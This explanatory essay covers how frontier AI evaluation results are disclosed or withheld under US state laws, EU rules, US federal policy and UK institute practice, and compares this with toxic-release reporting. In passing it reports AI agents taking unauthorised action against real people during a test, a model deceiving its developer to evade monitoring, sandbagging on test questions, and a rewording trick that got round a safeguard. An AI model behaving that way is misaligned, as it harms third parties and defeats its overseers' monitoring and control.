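# Confidential and public disclosure of frontier AI evaluation results

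## What an evaluation result contains and who can be told

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they usually test whether it can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations, and government institutes run them too. The evaluation result is everything the test produces, from a one-line verdict to the record of every exchange with the model. A developer can give the result to a government agency in confidence, publish it, or share more of it with some readers than with others.

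Deciding how much to disclose is hard because the details that let readers check a test can also help people who want to misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, described this problem for biology in its March 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Fuller reports earn trust and let other researchers repeat and improve the tests, but they can also create an information hazard, meaning a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Compulsory disclosure has been tried in another field. Since 1987, US industrial plants have had to report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Whether that experience applies to AI depends partly on what there is to publish, and an evaluation result is much more complicated than the amount of solvent a plant releases.

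### How testers look for a dangerous ability

Testers start by defining a threat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 survey of industry practice, describes how developers work with specialists to identify who might attempt a harm and what currently stops them. Such an obstacle is called a bottleneck. If the specialists think that untrained attackers mostly fail at the laboratory work, the evaluation should measure whether a model enables novices to complete it.

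Testers choose tasks to suit the threat, and the tasks vary greatly in cost. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, runs automatically and lets a developer compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, but the scores are often only loosely related to real harm. Trials with people are more closely related. Recruits attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates.

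*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 77 novices had access to leading AI models and the web, while 76 others had only the web. Both groups spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that stood in for making a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) finished the core tasks, so there was no detectable difference. The group with the models did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

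Whatever the tasks, testers try to get the model to do its best, which practitioners call elicitation. They improve the prompts, attach software tools and use a version that refuses as little as possible, since a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. Better elicitation can raise scores a great deal. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a published test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With better tooling built by another team, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

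Barnett and Thiergart conclude that an evaluation can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. A single demonstration can show that a model has an ability, but a finding that it lacks one is only as reliable as the evaluators' effort to find it, and readers cannot judge that effort without seeing the method. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more transparency for negative findings than for positive ones.

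The testers compare the score with a threshold. Several developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making a weapon. Someone then has to translate these descriptions into a number, which takes a lot of judgement and which the Frontier Model Forum counts among the most difficult parts of the exercise. One natural threshold is expert performance. If a novice using the model does far worse than a trained virologist, developers assume that lack of expertise still holds novices back.

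Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse and filters that block dangerous requests or answers. A pre-mitigation result describes the model without safeguards, and a post-mitigation result describes it with them. OpenAI's first safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, promised a scorecard showing risk levels with and without safeguards. The company has since divided its reporting into Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

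Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that either the pre-mitigation or the post-mitigation figure can mislead on its own. The pre-mitigation figure approximates what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, while the post-mitigation figure approximates what someone gets by asking. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have to make a version without safeguards for the pre-mitigation test.

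Someone who sees only models' knowledge scores can miss large differences in how often the models comply with dangerous requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment with two OpenAI models of the time, o1 and GPT-4o. The researchers had no access to unsafeguarded models, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals. Both models got 70 to 75% right. When the researchers rewrote the questions as plainly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

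### The parts of a result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model helps novices with laboratory troubleshooting. It recruits 100 people with no laboratory training and gives half of them web search and the other half web search plus the model with its safeguards off. Each person faces ten harmless problems, such as a yeast culture that has stopped growing or a food dye that will not separate on paper. These problems are invented in the spirit of the 100 routine tasks in OpenAI's November 2026 benchmark, *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*.

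The search group solves 150 of its 500 problems (30%), and the model group solves 275 (55%). This gain of 25 percentage points exceeds the 20-point threshold the developer had set. Testers then switch the safeguards on and send 100 requests that the developer's rules forbid. The model answers 4, but it answers 35 after one tester finds a way to reword the requests.

| Part of the result | In the invented evaluation | What a reader can do with it |
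|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | The developer tested for help to laboratory novices before release | Ask how it came out |
| The conclusion | The model crossed the threshold | Ask what safeguards the developer has added |
| The score | 55% against 30%, a gain of 25 points where the limit was 20 | See how close the call was |
| The method | 100 novices in two groups, ten problems each, safeguards off | Judge whether the test was sound, or repeat it |
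| The tasks and transcripts | The problems, the answers and every exchange with the model | Check the marking, or train a later model to pass |
| The safeguard weaknesses | The rewording that raised 4 answers to 35 | Repair the safeguard, or get round it |

Each part of a result can be disclosed without the others, and a reader who sees only one may badly misjudge the rest. "Crossed the threshold" sounds definite even when the true gain could lie just under the limit. Here, treating all 1,000 attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 19 to 31 points, and the real uncertainty is probably wider because each person made ten attempts. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry, ISED, recommends such intervals for almost every evaluation. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from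 74% to 89%.

Transcripts can change how a score should be interpreted. Many readers took the trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence that laboratory work depends on manual skill that no text can supply. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat records and notebooks for one of the trial's tasks. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as completing a planning step correctly. The re-examination found that only 29 had started the lab work with a plan that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original coding. Bad advice from the models had caused part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody could have learned this from the headline figures, but a developer would hesitate to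 publish detailed records of people getting laboratory help from a model.

The safeguard weakness takes only one sentence to describe, but it can change whether a model is fit for release. Bowen and colleagues used a compliance rate of 20% as a purely illustrative limit. The invented model passes by that standard when it answers 4 requests in 100, but fails when the trick raises the number to 35. Under their scheme, a capable model that refuses reliably may be fit for release through a controlled online service, while one that complies needs stronger safeguards before any release.

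The sensitivity of a part can also depend on what the test found. The Frontier Model Forum divides the information in biological evaluations into 18 kinds and marks eight, including the key findings and the names of the models, as kinds whose proper audience may change with the result. But if a developer publishes its scores when they are low and withholds them when they are high, withholding them reveals the outcome.

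### Audiences between one agency and everyone

Confidential reporting means giving results to a government agency that is not allowed to publish them. Public disclosure means releasing them to everyone, usually in a model report, the document that a developer issues alongside a new model. Both can leave out most of the detail. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta publicly described its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, reporting no meaningful help to malicious users without indicating whether the safeguards had been on.

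Several audiences lie between the single agency and the general public:

- Other developers can check their own models for the same ability or the same weakness. They are also competitors. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.
- Vetted researchers and outside evaluators can examine methods and records under non-disclosure agreements. Sometimes they get much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention that METR, an organisation that tests models, received a bare assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones.
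- Allied governments can compare results through bodies such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. ISED suggests that even records of how testers defeated a safeguard could pass securely between its members.

When a government institute or an outside group runs the test, the developer also needs to be told the results, and it may need the most detail because it has to fix any faults the test finds. Tiered disclosure means giving different audiences different amounts of detail about the same evaluation. Developers and governments have proposed several ways to define the tiers.

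The public includes many specialists whom no agency employs or lists as vetted researchers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for fuller public reporting because the methods are new, developers sometimes rush testing before release, and a wider pool of reviewers could find errors and suggest better tests. These reasons support publishing methods much more than they support publishing a working way to bypass a safeguard.

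### Secret results, secret rules and access to the model

People who argue about secrecy in AI testing often confuse three matters that can vary independently. US policy in 2026 includes an example of each.

Results are secret when someone has tested a model and outsiders cannot learn what the test showed. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had directed the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In the invented example, outsiders would not learn of the 25-point gain.

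When the rules are secret, outsiders, and perhaps the developer, cannot learn what counts as passing. The developer in the example might know that its model had gained 25 points but not that the limit was 20. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), for instance, sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model", and agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

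The law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor noted that developers would have little basis for challenging such a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside party to catch errors. The order also called for a voluntary testing framework. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement.

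Evaluators have a good technical reason to keep some test questions secret. Published questions end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having gained the ability being tested. ISED advises evaluators to hold back a large share of their questions for this reason. The same reason does not obviously justify keeping the threshold secret, and it hardly justifies keeping the score secret.

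Access to the model lets a government, or an evaluator it trusts, run its own tests. The June order provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access before a developer releases a covered model to other trusted partners. Access does not mean that the results will be published. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

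Access also comes in degrees. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where testers can only send requests and read the replies, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal workings and white-box access to all of them. They consider background information and time separately. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency that receives a confidential report without access has to trust the developer's score, while one with access and enough time can rerun the test, even if the result is never made public.

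Once these matters are separated, the choice between publishing and secrecy becomes a set of smaller choices about who should receive each part of a result and when. The timing can matter as much as the audience. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that information about a specific weakness could be shared more widely once the developer has repaired it, or after a set period such as 12 months. In the invented evaluation, the rewording trick is dangerous when a tester finds it but nearly useless to an attacker after a full repair. The conclusion that the model crossed the threshold, however, is most useful early, to people who can still act on it before release.

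## Who is told what under present rules

In the American states that regulate frontier developers, who learns about an evaluation result depends mainly on whether the company has released the model. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk tests when it releases a model. If it uses a model only internally, it sends a summary to a state agency, which must keep it confidential. In the European Union, the regulator receives a full report and the public gets a shorter one. The US federal government has no disclosure law for these tests, and in June 2026 it reportedly told its own testing centre to stop publishing.

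### Three state laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, who published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the law that followed, SB 53, as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. It calls the law "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

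The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one. Each must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses.

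"Catastrophic risk" here means only the risk that a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from human control. A test of how well a model coaches a human hacker therefore seems to fall outside the duty, although the results could matter a great deal to people defending a network.

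The statute also leaves open how much a summary must contain. In the invented evaluation, a model raised novices' success at laboratory problems from 30% to 55%. If the developer counts that test as part of its catastrophic-risk assessment, it has to publish something about the result. A sentence stating that the model crossed the threshold and that the developer added safeguards might be enough. The law does not require the developer to publish the score, the method, the problems or the rewording that defeated the safeguards. It encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the best industry practice, and it lets them redact what they publish.

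The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer that reports little runs less risk under this rule than one that reports a lot and gets something wrong.

The duty to publish begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving an evaluator access does not count as deployment. A company could therefore use a model internally for months, perhaps to help build the next one, without publishing anything about it. During that time, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

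The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from requests under the state's public-records law. The legislature had to give a reason for the exemption, and it found that such documents "may contain information that could threaten public safety". That reason is plausible for a description of a weakness but less plausible for a conclusion stated without details, and the exemption covers both.

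The office also receives confidential reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count as an incident, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. The state therefore learns of an alarming result from such a test only if the developer includes it in a summary. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The law does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many the office received or whether any caused alarm.

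The whistleblower rules protect employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The new protections do not mention reports to the press or the public. The employees' reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law. The governor signed an original version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's requirements for a published transparency report and confidential quarterly summaries. In New York, the summaries go to an office in the Department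 of Financial Services.

New York requires a little more. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risk, get the office's agreement to any alternative to the quarterly schedule, and report incidents within 72 hours. The office may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, where they stay exempt from disclosure. California's law provides for sharing incident and employee reports but does not mention the summaries.

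More important in the long run, the New York office may consider additional publication requirements when it makes rules, so it could ask for fuller public results without a new statute. The bill also appears to contain a drafting error. Its exemption for internal-use assessments cites the section on published documents instead of the section that creates the confidential summaries, and someone seeking a summary could try to exploit the discrepancy.

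Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers publish. Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, and most of the act's provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act copies California's scheme but requires the published summaries to be machine-readable, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. From 2028 large developers must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

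The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, subject to any confidentiality rules the developer imposes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it, so a private auditor could see more than the state does.

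The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to rerun any evaluation. If the invented developer tested its model badly but followed its framework exactly, the audit might find nothing wrong.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American states' laws. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure. Developers can meet the resulting duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, commits signatories to completing a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market and to reporting on it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

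The AI Office receives the evaluation results in a full Model Report. The public gets a summarised version, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

A signatory's framework must also contain forecasts that none of the three American state laws requires. The developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and explains the assumptions behind the estimate. These forecasts give regulators early warning but would also show rivals something of the company's plans, which helps explain why developers might tell the AI Office more than they would tell the public. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to keep such information confidential.

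The AI Office also has more power to follow up on what it receives. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to examine a model, so the office has to trust the developer's summary.

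| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results at release | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, with incident reports in 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same in machine-readable form, and a redacted audit report | Summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports in 72 hours | January 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
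| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summarised reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and Model Report | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing required | Voluntary early access to models, classified cyber assessments | June 2026 |

Under each of the four laws, the developer writes the summary that the public reads. An outsider who suspects that a summary is too favorable has to find other evidence, and one obvious source is a government institute that has tested the same model.

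### Washington stops publishing

Federal testing used to be partly public. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, and in 2024 the institute reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Late that year it worked with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. AISI lists a public post on each test.

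The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept publishing reports, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI then signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release.

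Accounts credit CAISI with more than 40 evaluations but differ on whether it completed or published that many. AISI and a June 2026 letter from Senator Ted Budd together list five public reports, even counting the joint tests of 2024. Neither AISI nor Budd claims to list every report, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that 40 is a count of completed evaluations and that most of the results stayed with CAISI and the developers.

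Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 then shifted federal testing towards the security agencies through its classified cyber tests. The order, as published in the Federal Register, also offers nondisclosure terms to developers who give the government early access, and it rules out compulsory licensing. Its stated aims include hardening computer systems against attack and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

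The order creates a clearinghouse, run with industry, to confirm software flaws and distribute patches, so a flaw that a model finds could reach the people able to fix it. It creates no similar channel for telling the public how capable the model is. The classified process covers only cyber abilities, so the order itself gives no basis for classifying biological results.

Keeping everything inside government also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Fewer people can misuse a result that is kept secret, but an attacker would know where to look for it.

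A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented it. The article, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, cited unnamed sources, who linked the instruction to growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing and sharing its findings within government.

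Security may not have been the only motive. The same sources described a dispute over who should review models. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly one of those who gave the instruction and one of those the order favoured. The White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which does not explain why CAISI should stop publishing.

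Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency has an important role. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's DeepSeek reports let American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The DeepSeek example is good evidence that publication can be useful, but a government can more easily publish a foreign company's weaknesses than those of a domestic company whose cooperation it needs.

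Later publications fit that pattern. The halt was not total, since in July AISI published a preliminary assessment, done jointly with CAISI, of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. But AISI's list of publications up to late October includes no other joint report with CAISI after June. One joint report on a foreign model is weak evidence that CAISI has resumed its earlier practice.

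### The secret framework

Officials went through the June order's voluntary testing framework with companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details. The order does not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. It was also unclear who the "trusted partners" with early access to models would be, and whether allied governments could qualify.

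According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those at the meeting. The White House declined to comment to Axios, and Forlini found it unclear whether officials were protecting national security, avoiding outside advice or had some other reason. The case for secrecy must therefore mostly be inferred. A defender could reasonably argue that publishing the framework might reveal what the government can and cannot detect, or that developers will speak more freely if the terms stay private.

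The secrecy matters even though participation is voluntary. In June the government had in effect taken Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, and it worked with the company on security before the models became available again. A developer that knows this may feel obliged to take part. People outside the process cannot tell whether a similar decision in the future follows the framework, departs from it or is unrelated to it.

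The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a hidden framework defeats the purpose of outside testing, which is to give people a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If nobody knows the criteria or the outcome, both approvals and refusals invite suspicion of favouritism. Cato agrees that the government should withhold details that could help someone mount a cyberattack, but it sees no such danger in publishing the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

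Criteria that revealed the test questions would be sensitive. A developer could, for example, train its model to get them wrong if a high score brought restrictions. Publishing which abilities the government looks for, and who decides, would reveal much less.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar request in a letter to the president, asking for disclosure of the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". The signatories accept that some parts may have to stay confidential. They argue that the government is acquiring the power to restrict the public's access to important technology, that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes legislation, and that a private process favours the largest companies.

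Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, notes that the letter's signatories range from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen on the left. This range suggests that support for the letter does not depend on one view of AI risk. The demand is also modest, because the signatories ask for the rules of the process and do not ask the government to publish its findings about any particular model.

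In early September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, seeking the framework and the legal authority behind it. The government soon produced 132 pages, nearly all redacted. The AI critic Gary Marcus posted images of them and, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the correspondence.

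Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer, told Marcus that rules known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and allow mistakes that openness could prevent. The Information reported that the government's November letter refusing to produce key documents came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, had reportedly helped to halt CAISI's reports in June.

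The secret terms of federal testing agreements could also affect what developers must disclose under state law. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal testing agreement barred a developer from publishing certain results, the developer might claim that the contract overrides its disclosure duty under SB 53. No public evidence shows that such a clause exists, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the terms are secret.

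### What Britain published

The British government has continued to publish results about American models. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on three OpenAI models that the institute had tested on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network's builders had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke in without human help, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

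Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated computing cost of $50. Anyone can use those figures. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high for attacks on a well-defended system.

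AISI also disclosed reasons to treat the results with caution. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A one-line verdict would have left all of this out, and readers might have concluded that anyone with an OpenAI account could now break into a company.

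The public abstract describes the aim of the test and the type of network and links to a full paper, but it contains no attack steps. Companies and officials can see that they should review their defences without knowing how the models got in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, immediately told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

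The US order classifies the government's own measurements of models' cyber abilities, while Britain, a close ally, publishes its measurements of models built by American companies. This makes it harder to argue that such results must stay secret because of their subject. The US government can still argue that its tests draw on secret knowledge of real systems, which Britain's tests on a simulated network need not reveal. That would be a clearer reason to withhold the test methods than the results.

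AISI does not seem to have lost access by publishing either. The institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs who drafted the EU's code remark, and it depends on developers' cooperation. After publishing cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, it was still able to test OpenAI's newest model with the safeguards off. Developers may have had a say in what AISI released, so this does not prove that they would accept publication of whatever it found.

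AISI has also disclosed its own failures. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute issued an incident report, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. An agency free to keep such an episode confidential would have had a strong incentive to do so.

One clear limitation of the December report was its timing. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to customers in mid-November, about two weeks before the public learned the result. Defenders could still act on the result, but nobody outside OpenAI and the governments involved could use AISI's finding to question the release beforehand.

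### Bills in Congress and developers' promises

Congress may eventually settle the federal rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

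These powers would give officials more evaluation results than they have now, whether or not the public saw them. Approval before release makes it more pressing to decide what to publish, since a company, its rivals and its customers would all want to know why a regulator had approved or refused a release. Evaluators inside a company would see drafts, failed tests and trade secrets, and the case for keeping these confidential is much stronger. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to publish the summaries those states require.

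Before a release, the public depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. For example, while its forthcoming Astra model was still in testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human intervention. OpenAI published the level's definition along with its preliminary conclusion, though no American state law would have required it to do so at that stage.

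A company used to have only reputational reasons to keep a promise to report, like those in OpenAI's framework. Under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own published framework, so a commitment to publish results could be enforceable if the framework includes it. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully withdraw a promise it regretted, and the risk of penalties might discourage companies from making such promises at all.

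## What happened when factories had to publish their toxic releases

People who want AI developers to publish their evaluation results can point to a law that made factories publish their pollution. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Publication caused firms to pollute less.
2. It did so beyond what a confidential report to an agency would have done.
3. AI evaluations yield a figure whose improvement means less danger.
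4. AI developers face audiences able to punish a bad figure.

The conclusion that publishing evaluation results would make AI models less dangerous depends on all four premises. Premise 1 seems the most likely to be true. Reported toxic releases in the United States fell by more than 40% between 1988 and 1999, under a law that did not require any factory to reduce them. But other factors were also reducing pollution in those years, and some of the fall may have been in reported releases rather than actual ones.

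### The register

In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate gas at a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Soon afterwards the company had another serious leak at its plant in West Virginia (Currie and Schmieder, 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*). Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which dealt mainly with preparing towns for chemical accidents.

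The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) was a last-minute addition to that act. According to Graham and Miller's *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001), neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in it. Simply providing information seemed weak compared with legal limits backed by penalties.

The law originally covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. A plant has to report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. For each such chemical, the plant reports on a standard form how many pounds it released into air and water, put on land or injected underground, and how many it sent elsewhere for disposal. Most of these releases are intentional and legal. The list began with about 300 chemicals and had grown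 to more than 600 by 1995.

The EPA then publishes the figures plant by plant, so anyone can compare companies and follow them over time. But plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, the register counts pounds without regard to how poisonous each chemical is, and the public sees the numbers more than a year late.

The first national data, published on 19 June 1989, covered 1987, and the totals were far larger than people had expected. In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that industry put 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and he recalled that industry denounced the figure as paranoia. The register showed 2.7 billion pounds, including some chemicals the EPA later removed from the list.

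Most of the decline in toxic releases came early. Graham and Miller report that releases fell 37% from 1988 to 1993, another 10% by 1998 and 4% in the following year, which compounds to a 46% decline. Other researchers give totals of 40% or 43%, probably because they counted slightly different sets of chemicals and plants. EPA officials thought the decline slowed because firms had made the cheap changes first and a booming economy was raising production.

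Changes in releases also differed widely between industries, and a few plants accounted for much of the national total. Between 1988 and 1999, chemical manufacturers cut their releases by 56% and metal producers cut theirs by only 8%, while food and drink companies increased theirs by 62%. In 1999, 50 of almost 21,000 manufacturing plants accounted for 31% of the national total.

A few plants can account for much of a national trend. Three pulp and paper mills produced 40% of the total reduction in discharges into rivers and lakes since 1988, for reasons other than embarrassment over their published figures. One mill had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA.

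Fung and O'Rourke, in *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up*, credit the register's success to the public concentrating its pressure on the worst polluters. Newspapers printed lists of the top polluters every year, and Graham and Miller write that the overriding goal of executives who decided to act was to be off the next list. In a survey of corporate leaders, over half said that pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behaviour.

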